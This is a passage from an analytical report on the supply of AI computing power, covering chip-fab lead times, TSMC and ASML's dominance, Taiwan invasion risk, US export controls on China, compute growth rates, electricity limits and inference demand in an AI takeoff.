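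Demand could fall. Investors worry about an AI bubble, and in late 2026 there were calls for American AI developers to slow down because of the dangers of AI. A market analyst in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) warned that chipmakers would quickly be affected if the biggest buyers began to pace their spending. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but isn't sure it won't dip before then. When analysts asked for the schedule of TSMC's additional $100 billion investment in Arizona, he said it would depend on the market.

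TSMC's caution about expanding has already limited the supply of AI chips. The AI build-out took off in late 2022, but the company's annual capital spending didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025, and SemiAnalysis says TSMC badly misjudged demand. If it had started an extra fab in 2023, that fab would probably have been coming into use in 2026. But few people in 2023 could have been sure that the boom would last, and chipmakers face the same uncertainty about fabs that would open in 2030.

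Long contracts move some of the risk to the buyers. Jacobs reports that many customers now commit to purchases for three to four years, and that Samsung wants contracts of three to five. ASML says such contracts are part of the reason its own customers are willing to order so far ahead. But these contracts suit upgrades better than new fabs, because a three-year contract that began when construction started would end before the fab was in full production.

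According to Epoch AI, investors are similarly cautious. They could in theory fund a thousandfold increase in computing power at once, but they are more likely to fund a tenfold increase and see what it earns before deciding on the next. When Sam Altman of OpenAI tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Such doubts should fade quickly once a takeoff begins, but fabs would still take as long to build.

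### How far AI could shorten the wait

An engineer who develops AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States estimates that if AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed, the growth rate of chip manufacturing would rise by only 20 to 30% over the next two or three years. For leading-edge chips, this would mean growth of 16.8 to 18.2% a year instead of 14%. After three years, the world would have 8 to 11% more capacity than without the AI.

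The reasoning is that physical work, not office work, takes most of the time. AI could plan a fab, analyse its defects and train its technicians much faster, but ASML and its suppliers would still have to build the machines. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months before some of its faults appear. AI also couldn't replace trial wafers with simulations, because the manufacturing steps interact in ways that current models of the physics don't capture. Some faults show up only when a fab processes a thousand wafers a day, and its sensors may not record the signal that would reveal the cause. If they don't, even a perfect analyst would have to run more wafers to find it.

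The engineer doesn't expect humanoid robots to change much either. Leading-edge fabs already run automatically, apart from maintenance and repair. A robot that put the wrong seal into a $300 million machine could cause enormous losses, so fabs would test it for months before relying on it.

This is a useful account of what happens inside a fab, but the engineer admits that the figure of 20 to 30% is a guess. The physical delays explain why growth would not become ten times as fast, but not why the gain should be 30% rather than, say, 100%. The estimate also gives ASML's output of EUV machines as about 65 a quarter in some places and 65 a year in others. The yearly figure matches ASML's capacity for 2026. The quarterly figure may come from confusing EUV machines with lithography machines of all kinds, of which ASML sold 67 new ones in the first quarter of 2026.

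The baseline also looks low now. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML go from 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML hasn't come close to that, but it is considering an increase from 65 to about 110 over the same period in response to ordinary commercial demand. If demand alone can raise output by 70%, ASML's production rate is less fixed than the estimate suggests.

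Construction takes up two to three years of the wait for a new fab, but the argument about robots is mostly about running one. Epoch AI suggests that robots could also speed up construction, though it calls this very speculative. AI that works only at a computer would help less. If planning, design and paperwork account for one year of a four-and-a-half-year project, doing them instantly would still leave three and a half years.

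A stronger case for AI is that it could help existing fabs produce more chips. ASML's next standard EUV machine, due in early 2027, will expose 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, which is 13% more from the same floor space. ASML expects to reach about 330 by 2031. It also sells upgrades for machines already in use. Many of these are mainly software, so they raise output at once and take up little machine time. AI should be well suited to this kind of work and to finding the causes of defects. If it helped fabs expose 13% more wafers and raise their yield from 70% to 90%, they would produce 45% more good chips without new buildings, compared with the 8 to 11% in the Samsung engineer's estimate.

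The yields in this example are illustrative, and the gain would be smaller where yields are already high. Faster lithography also helps only if the other machines in the fab can keep up. Both improvements have limits, and yield, for example, can't exceed 100%. But they could arrive within months, and a single jump of that size would matter in a takeoff lasting a few years.

There is less evidence so far of AI's own contribution. ASML has a partnership with the French AI company Mistral and, according to TipRanks, said in October 2025 that it would build AI into its whole range of products to improve their performance and output. That was a plan, and it doesn't show how many extra wafers AI has helped produce. The throughput figures above come from ASML's ordinary engineering, so AI would have to improve on them to count as a speed-up.

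Governments could also push much harder than the market does. The United States built about 96,000 aircraft in 1944, several times as many as in 1940. Wartime governments could turn car factories over to aircraft. The nearest equivalent now would be to take over the lines that make chips for phones and computers, but AI is already on course to use most of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity. Epoch AI thinks an "AI Manhattan Project", with strong political will and massive spending up front, might shorten lead times, but it notes that there is little evidence on how much time extra money would save. A government could also guarantee to buy the chips, so that chipmakers needn't fear idle fabs, but ASML's suppliers would still need training and fabs would still have to run trial wafers. Wei similarly thinks TSMC's rivals need time more than money.

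Davidson, who describes self-copying robot factories, is much more optimistic than the Samsung engineer about physical production once AGI exists. Even so, his takeoff model includes a one-year delay between an advance in chip technology and the commercial release of chips that use it. He meant this as an average over improvements that existing fabs can make and improvements that need new fabs.

One year is short by the standards of 2026. Wei says that customers spend two to three years learning to design a complex chip for a new process, then another one or two getting it qualified and into high-volume production. AI might reduce the design work to almost nothing, but much of the rest consists of making and testing physical chips. If the improvement needs a new fab, the delay is closer to four or five years. Davidson acknowledges that, after the release, it still takes months or years to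 make enough of the new chips to form a significant part of the world's computing power.

Davidson also accepts that the delay could be longer if the makers of chipmaking machines have to build new factories. ASML's expansion in 2026 shows that this is a realistic worry. He agrees that longer delays would make software progress more important, relative to hardware, than it is in his model.

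## How few firms and places make AI chips

ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, gets the machines' mirrors from a single supplier, the German optics maker Zeiss. Other steps in making an AI processor have only a few more suppliers.

| Product | Main suppliers | Share of world revenue, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All |
| Optics for EUV machines | Zeiss (Germany) | All |
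| Contract chipmaking, old and new processes | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), SMIC (China) | 72.5%, 5.9%, 5.4% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | 50%, 33%, 18% |
| All DRAM memory | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron, CXMT (China) | 38%, 29%, 21%, 9% |

TSMC held a record 72.5% of the global contract chipmaking market in the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) lists its rivals' shares. These figures understate TSMC's position in AI, because they include simple chips for cars and appliances. A common estimate in 2023 put its share of the most advanced chips at about 90%. Intel makes chips mainly for its own products and isn't among the ten largest contract manufacturers.

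The HBM figures, also for the second quarter, are from the market tracker Counterpoint Research, as reported by 박 (2026) in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. The DRAM figures are Counterpoint's for the third quarter, from The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). TSMC also dominates advanced packaging.

### Why there are so few

One reason is cost. Samsung's contract chipmaking business took in $12.6 billion in 2025, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). Matching TSMC's 2026 budget for buildings and equipment would take about five years of that revenue. Samsung could use profits from its memory chips, but it would be risking them on capacity for customers it doesn't yet have.

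A rival with enough money would still need practice on large numbers of wafers to make the chips well. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimates that 26% of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, against 90% of TSMC's (Heffernan (2026), in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*). TSMC gets about three and a half times as many working chips from the same number of wafers. Part of the gap is due to SMIC's older lithography machines, which have to print the finest layers in several passes.

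Customers are also slow to change supplier, because a processor designed for TSMC's process can't be made on Samsung's without a redesign. They are slow to change even their interposer supplier, because each interposer is specific to a processor. Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* explains that GlobalFoundries will have to match its design rules, manufacturing and qualification tests to TSMC's before its interposers can go into TSMC's packages.

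These advantages reinforce each other. More customers bring TSMC more wafers to learn from and more money for the next fab. Its share of contract chipmaking rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, while Samsung's fell from 9.4% to 7.2%.

The leading supplier of HBM has lost ground quickly. In the year to mid-2026, SK Hynix's share of the market fell from 64% to 50%, while Samsung's rose from 15% to 33%. Samsung had started shipping a new generation, HBM4, in February, using a more advanced DRAM process than its competitors. Common standards make it easier for buyers to switch memory suppliers, since one company's stack can often replace another's. But Samsung was already a very large memory maker, and the same three companies still make nearly all HBM.

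### How a local event becomes a worldwide delay

If SK Hynix stopped production for six months, Samsung and Micron could not make up for the lost output, because memory is already scarce. Up to half of the world's new AI processors would have no high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and TSMC would have to store the chips it had made for them.

How soon a disruption would reduce chip supply depends on which step of production it affects. A fire at a packaging plant would reduce deliveries within weeks. If ASML's factory closed, chip production would continue at first on machines already installed, but fabs due to open over the next year or two would lack equipment. Minor materials can matter too. TSMC has begun looking into equipment with fewer rare-earth components in case China restricts exports, according to a Reuters report cited in Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I.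 Demand Surges* (2026).

In all these cases, the chips already in data centres would keep running, so AI developers would keep their existing computing power but lose most of its growth.

The most serious case is Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A 2023 review of Davidson's takeoff model estimated that a Chinese invasion would set AI back by about 20 months, the length of TSMC's lead in manufacturing technology. The reviewer assumed that an invasion would destroy TSMC's fabs or the expertise needed to run them, and that nobody could then make chips as good until a rival caught up.

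This is probably too short for the chips and may be too long for AI. A rival that could match TSMC's best chips would still have to make enough of them, and Samsung's contract business earns about a twelfth as much as TSMC's. New leading-edge fabs take four to five years, and their builders would all need EUV machines at once. Suppose the lost fabs had held 150 of these machines, an illustrative number. Replacing them would take all of ASML's planned output for 2027 and more than half of what it hopes to build in 2028.

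On the other hand, the estimate counts a pause in chip improvement as a pause in AI progress. Researchers could keep improving algorithms and running them on existing chips. An invasion might therefore cut the supply of new AI chips for four years or more but only slow AI progress, rather than stop it for 20 months. The size of the slowdown would depend on how far research can advance without more computing power.

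An invasion could stop Taiwan's fabs without destroying anything, and so could a long blockade, because the fabs run on imported fuel, chemicals and spare parts. If the fabs survived, production could resume much sooner than after a war.

Estimates of how likely China is to attack Taiwan vary widely. International relations scholars surveyed in April 2023 put the chance of an attack within a year at about 24% on average, and no attack occurred in that time. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus at the time put the chance of a full-scale invasion at 30% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Spread evenly over the years to 2030, the first figure is roughly 5% a year, or about 15% over a three-year takeoff. A 15% chance of a 20-month delay adds only three months to the average forecast, so the risk matters mainly as a small chance of a very long delay.

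These forecasts are old, and a takeoff could change the odds. If AI became decisive for military power, China would have more reason to cut off its rivals' chips, but also more to lose from a war with a country that was ahead in AI.

### Making chips outside Taiwan

Chipmakers are spreading production across more countries, but most of the new capacity that matters for AI won't start until 2027 or later.

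| Project | Product | Expected start |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's first Arizona fab | 4-nanometre chips | Running since late 2024 |
| TSMC's second Arizona fab | 3-nanometre chips | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC's second fab in Japan | 3-nanometre chips | 2028 |
| GlobalFoundries, New York | Interposers | First half of 2028 |
| Amkor, Arizona | Packaging compatible with CoWoS | 2028 |
| TSMC's Arizona packaging plant | Advanced packaging | 2029 |

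TSMC's third Arizona fab should begin receiving equipment in September 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). If it then progresses as fast as the second, it will start production around the middle of 2028. On 4 December 2026, TSMC broke ground on the fifth phase of the site. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) puts the company's total planned investment there at $265 billion, for ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. At the usual pace, a fab started now would reach full output around 2031.

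Packaging is the weak point until at least 2028. TSMC already makes AI chips in Arizona, but it sends all the wafers to Taiwan for packaging. The dates for Amkor's plant and TSMC's own come from The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York*. Amkor's date may slip, since Hardwareluxx's *GlobalFoundries fertigt für TSMC zukünftig Silicon Interposer* reported in October that construction had not begun. If TSMC lost its Taiwanese plants in 2027, the Arizona fabs could still make processor chips, but no plant would be ready to package them.

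Intel already offers advanced packaging in the United States, so it is the most obvious substitute. But a chip designed for TSMC's CoWoS would need a new package design and new tests, and Intel would need enough spare capacity. GlobalFoundries could help only by making interposers. Its contract with TSMC is worth only about $400 million a year, and the companies haven't disclosed how many it will make. Another company would still have to attach the chips, assemble the package and test it.

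Elon Musk's planned Terafab could eventually add another chipmaker. Musk is aiming for a test chip in mid-2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, but admits the schedule is very uncertain. TSMC has discussed working with the project and is also looking at sites in Texas.

TSMC is also expanding at home. Of the nearly 20 chipmaking and packaging facilities it has in development, 13 are in Taiwan, Observer reports. Its fabs abroad would limit the damage from a war or an earthquake in Taiwan, but they don't reduce the world's growing dependence on TSMC itself.

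### Export controls and China

The United States has used this concentration to restrict China's supply of AI chips. ASML doesn't sell EUV machines to China, and controls also limit Chinese access to advanced chips and HBM. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain limited to 5- to 7-nanometre-class processes until at least the end of the decade.

For now, memory is the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a processor launched in 2022, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei is adding less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

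Even Huawei's current output depends partly on foreign parts. About 430,000 of its chips use stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from an older generation, and 750,000 use slower memory that isn't HBM. Chinese-made HBM is enough for only about 240,000. If Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as China makes in 2028 would raise that to only about 11%, because by then Huawei's weaker processors would account for more of the gap.

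China can build data centres and supply them with electricity, but it lacks good enough chips to put in them. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre by that measure, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. Colossus 2 uses about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Horinger therefore has 18% of the power of Colossus 2, which gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each watt.

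However, comparing single sites exaggerates the national gap. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, as reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Horinger accounts for less than 2% of that. The total includes imported and smuggled chips, and about 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies use remotely in foreign data centres.

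Before November 2026, the institute expected this remote access to grow to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, and China's total to 8.8 million. That month, a new US rule began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. If the rule prevented all further growth in remote access, the total would still reach 7 million, an increase of about 50% instead of 90%. The effect will depend on how many licences the government grants and whether it can find out who is renting the chips.

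The United States has also eased its export controls. Since January 2026 it has considered applications to sell China the H200, a stronger version of the H100. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. But Chinese regulators have told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips, and Nvidia's chief executive said in May that the company had largely conceded the Chinese market.

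### Whether the controls slow the frontier

The controls appear to have delayed Chinese AI by months rather than years. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China but leads by only about 6.5 months. Without distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, the lead would be about 13 months.

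A 16-fold cut in computing power could delay the frontier by more than a year, because the leading developers can't learn from more advanced models built by others, as Chinese developers can.

The controls do little to slow those leaders directly. As long as TSMC can sell everything it makes, a processor that doesn't go to China can go to another buyer. The January licensing policy requires exporters to show that sales to China won't leave American customers short. An invasion of Taiwan, by contrast, would cut off the leaders' main source of new chips, while Huawei could keep getting processors from SMIC.

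Export controls could still slow the frontier indirectly, if a larger lead made American companies more willing to hold back for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that a larger lead would be enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be, nobody had a clear answer.

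## How fast working computing power can grow

An AI processor adds no computing power until it is installed in a data centre with electricity and cooling. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 processors by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if a chip takes three months to go from sale to service, or about 12 million if it takes six. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months. By the end of the year, installation took the company only weeks.

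A constant delay like this doesn't slow the growth of computing power in use. Growth slows if the delay gets longer, for example because buildings or power connections aren't ready, or if chip sales slow down.

### What Epoch AI has measured

Chip companies don't consistently publish their sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* combines earnings reports, analysts' estimates and news reports. It then converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents. Google's TPU v7 can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million. Most of the estimates could be about 1.5 times too high or too low. They also rely on the peak speeds in the chips' specifications, which real workloads may not reach.

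By this measure, the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips show up in the figures.

The total stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, so two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. If chipmakers sell 2.5 times as much computing power in 2026 as in 2025, the stock will grow about 2.7-fold. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock's annual growth will gradually settle at 2.5-fold too.

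| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity sold each quarter, worldwide | 2.5 times | Since 2024 |
| Total stock of computing capacity, worldwide | 3 times | 2025 |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3 times | Since August 2024 |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3 times | Since mid-2024 |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | 4 times | 2024 and 2025 |
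| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times | To late 2026 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times | 2023 to late 2026 |

According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months. SpaceX's Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million by the second half of 2026. But under the plans Epoch AI had collected by June, no site would exceed that until October 2027. Meta's Hyperion would then raise the record to 3.7 million in January 2028. Over the 18 months to January 2028, the record would double only about every ten months.

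### More chips, better chips and a larger share

Leading AI supercomputers became about 2.5 times as powerful each year between 2019 and 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes this growth equally to the number of chips and the performance of each chip, which both rose 1.6-fold a year. Each year, the cost of the machines also rose 1.9-fold and their power needs doubled.

The world's total computing power has grown in a similar way. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and a dollar has bought about 30% more computing power each year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives growth of 2.2 times a year, a little below the 2.5 times that Epoch AI measured.

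A single AI developer's computing power can grow faster than this if the developer takes a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because its newer chips were also more efficient, its computing power roughly quadrupled each year. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, which gives it a lot of computing power without adding to the world's supply of chips.

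This source of growth has to run out, because a share can't exceed 100%. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips. If they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples, their share after t years is

20% × (4/3)^t

AI developers' share of the world's AI computing power doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in about five. If the world total grows only 2.5-fold a year, they would need every AI chip in the world in less than three and a half years. They could not use the whole total, because Google and Meta own about a third of it and need much of that third for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

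After that, the two companies could keep quadrupling their computing power only if the world's total quadrupled too. Epoch AI estimates that this would require the world's capital spending on AI to more than double every year, even with better chips. Spending would rise from about $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 7% of today's world economy. That would be affordable only if economic growth accelerated dramatically. If spending stayed flat, companies would still add new and better chips every year, but total computing power would grow much more slowly.

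### Whether bigger projects slow growth down

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that the growth of AI developers' computing power would soon slow, because larger investments take longer to carry out.

| A developer's investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
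| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| About $30 billion | Upgrading a fab | About 2 years |
| About $300 billion | Building a new fab | 4 to 5 years |

Between the first row and the last, investment rises 10,000-fold and the lead time rises by four to five years, so each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year. If investors are as cautious as Epoch AI expects, longer lead times also mean longer gaps between rounds of investment.

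OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, and Epoch AI took this to be growing 2.2-fold a year. A trillion dollars' worth is 67 times as much. Without any slowdown, getting there would take

log 67 / log 2.2 ≈ 5.3 years

and OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster in late 2030. Epoch AI's best guess was that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

A simple calculation gives nearly the same date. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale, so each round takes about a third of a year longer than the one before. If the first round takes 1 year, the next four take 1.3, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.4 years, and the final part-round takes 0.9. The total is 9.3 years, which gives a date of late 2034. If the extra lead time counted only once instead of in every round, the date would be late 2032. Epoch AI also considers it plausible that a tenfold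 increase adds only four months, which would make the date early 2032.

So far, growth in spending has sped up. At 2.2-fold growth, OpenAI's spending on compute would have risen from about $16 billion in 2025 to $35 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion.

One reason is that investors didn't wait for returns. Anthropic announced a $50 billion construction plan in November 2025, when its revenue was still below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind that plan, including loans for data centres not yet under construction. Suppliers helped by taking on some of the risk. Lenders charged 8.5% on a $4.5 billion loan that depended on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the chips. They charged 5.75% on a $24 billion loan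 that the chip supplier Broadcom partly guaranteed and that had first claim on Anthropic's payments.

Construction has also been faster than the table suggests. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. In 2025 it expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but Meta's more recent plans would make Hyperion the world's largest site by January 2028.

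However, these are mostly tests of individual developers, which can add computing power by renting existing chips. The world's total computing power depends on new fabs, whose lead times haven't shortened. The argument was premature for OpenAI and Anthropic, but it may still hold for the industry as a whole once fabs have no more room for upgrades.

In his 2023 takeoff model, Davidson assumed that spending on chips would double every three years, or grow by about 26% a year, which was much too low. In spring 2026, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to raise their combined capital spending by 77%, from $410 billion to $725 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* (2026). Some of the increase only covers higher prices. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its $190 billion budget to more expensive memory and other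 components. If the same proportion applied to all four companies, the real increase would be about 54%, still twice Davidson's rate. Alphabet and Amazon have since raised their budgets again.

Increasing spending faster makes AI arrive sooner, but leaves less room for growth during a later takeoff. Capital spending on AI is already close to 1% of the world economy. If it grew 70% a year, it would rise tenfold in just over four years, to nearly a tenth of what the world now produces.

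### Supply and demand for running AI

Developers use chips to train models and for inference, which means running the models for users. Language models read and write text in tokens, each about the length of a short word. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated how many tokens the world's chips could produce and compared this with demand.

Epoch AI's estimate assumes that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which provide about 40% of the world's AI computing power, run a single open model, Kimi K2.6. The model first reads the whole prompt at once, which takes so much arithmetic that the chips' calculation speed limits how fast it can read. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and memory speed limits this step because the chips have to fetch the model and its record of the conversation from memory for every token. Epoch AI calculated the speed of both steps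 and corrected the results with data from 111 test runs on real hardware.

The chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with prompts of 25,000 tokens, which are typical for coding agents, and 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens. The world's capacity for arithmetic is growing 3.4-fold a year and its memory speed 4.1-fold. The slower of the two sets the limit in the long run, so Epoch AI expects supply to grow 3.4-fold a year.

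Demand appears to be growing about tenfold a year, judging by the number of tokens Google processes and an estimate for all providers together. Epoch AI estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple can, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

At these growth rates, demand triples relative to supply each year. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, demand would overtake supply in about five months on the high estimate and in three years on the low one. If engineers gave their agents 128,000-token prompts, the high estimate would already be eight times what the chips could supply.

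The tenfold figure is the weakest part of the comparison. A small model needs far less chip time per token than a large one, so if small models account for most of the growth, demand for chips is growing more slowly than demand for tokens. Falling prices have also encouraged use. Epoch AI acknowledges both problems but still thinks that demand for large models is probably outgrowing supply.

It predicted that tokens from large models would become more expensive. By May there were already signs of scarcity. The price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% that year, and Anthropic had cut its users' quotas at busy times. But in November Nvidia said that token prices had fallen by almost 60% since May, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. Prices could fall during a chip shortage if users switched to smaller models and the chips produced more tokens per hour. The drop shows that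 scarce chips needn't make AI more expensive for most users.

Supply has also grown faster than chip sales suggest. In the year to autumn 2026, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, covers memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic. Memory and connections matter a great deal for agents because their prompts are long. If demand still grows tenfold a year, it outgrows this supply by a factor of about 2.2 a year instead of three. Smaller and more efficient models would narrow the gap further.

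### Electricity and places to build

In 2024, Epoch AI considered electricity and chip manufacturing the tightest limits on training through 2030, but still thought a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, some 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 used, would be feasible by then. The largest runs in mid-2026 use around 10^26 FLOP. To reach 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030, they would have to grow more than fivefold a year, slightly faster than they have in recent years and twice as fast as chip sales.

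The world's AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, as much as New York State uses at its peak, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI calculated this by adding up the power ratings of the chips sold and multiplying by 2.5 to allow for cooling, networking and other equipment. Power needs are doubling every year, more slowly than computing capacity, because hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year. A report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, covered in Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*, forecast that AI's power needs in the United States would grow from about 5 gigawatts to more than 50 by 2030. Ostrovsky (2026) calculates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the trend now points to 100 gigawatts. American industry used 120 gigawatts on average in 2025.

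The immediate difficulty is usually the connection to the grid. A region may generate enough electricity and still lack the substations and transmission lines to deliver hundreds of megawatts to one site. Many companies avoid the wait by burning natural gas on site. Elon Musk's xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days, but nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in nearby parts of Memphis. Latitude Media's *AI's power needs are growing exponentially* also reports a backlog of orders for new turbines.

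AI companies can afford to pay a lot to get electricity sooner. Google's chips for Anthropic, which total just over a gigawatt, cost about $35 billion, or $7 billion a year over a five-year lease. A gigawatt of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $1.3 billion a year. Even at double that price, electricity would cost well under half as much as the chips.

Data centres could also use the existing grid better. Power companies build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres partly shut down in those hours, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%. But operators don't like to leave expensive chips idle or interrupt a training run, and the technical problems are significant.

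A more recent obstacle is local opposition. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters rejected data-centre development, for reasons including electricity bills, water use and pollution. Some of the measures are permanent bans and others are 180-day pauses. Many limit a site's power, typically to 25 megawatts, while Colossus 2 uses almost 40 times that much.

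These votes will probably have little effect before late 2028. Large sites take about two years to build, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. More than 300 local bans nationwide had delayed only three projects by November, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. Those projects amount to 2.3 gigawatts, compared with 38 gigawatts due to come online by 2027. Developers can also build elsewhere, but good sites with a power connection are already scarce, and each new ban removes some.

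### Which limit matters most now

In late 2026, the supply of chips and memory is the main limit on the world's AI computing power. Contract prices for ordinary memory almost doubled in the first quarter of the year, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter it reported in November was 110% higher than a year earlier. If electricity and buildings were scarcer than chips, unused chips would pile up and buyers would stop competing for them. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said demand still exceeded supply and the company was trying to secure more wafers, packaging and other components. Microsoft expected to be short of processors and storage until at least the end of the year.

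The grid connection can still be the longest wait for a particular project. Kress also described land, power and finished buildings as critical. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* (2026) argues that electricity may be the next bottleneck, possibly soon if chip production expands as planned. If AI's power needs keep doubling each year, data centres will have to add about 60 gigawatts in 2027, twice New York State's peak demand. OpenAI's Sam Altman warned in November that several chipmakers may be counting on the same orders, and that companies can't keep opening new data centres faster and faster (Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*).

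Money could become the tightest limit before electricity does. Epoch AI thinks this unlikely in the near term, but in June it projected that the capital spending of five of the largest American technology companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Smaller companies are already under more strain. Kress said that many AI developers and specialised cloud companies were growing faster than their finances could support. CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter, and its chief executive said that there were limits to what it would pay to expand.

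## Whether scarce computing power would hold back automated AI research

If chips or money run short, AI developers can still get more out of the chips they have. The software feedback loop in Davidson's model needs no new hardware, because better software allows the same chips to run more and better AI researchers, which can then improve the software again. This loop might speed up AI progress enormously even if the supply of chips hardly changes, or it might soon stall because the AI researchers have too little computing power for their experiments.

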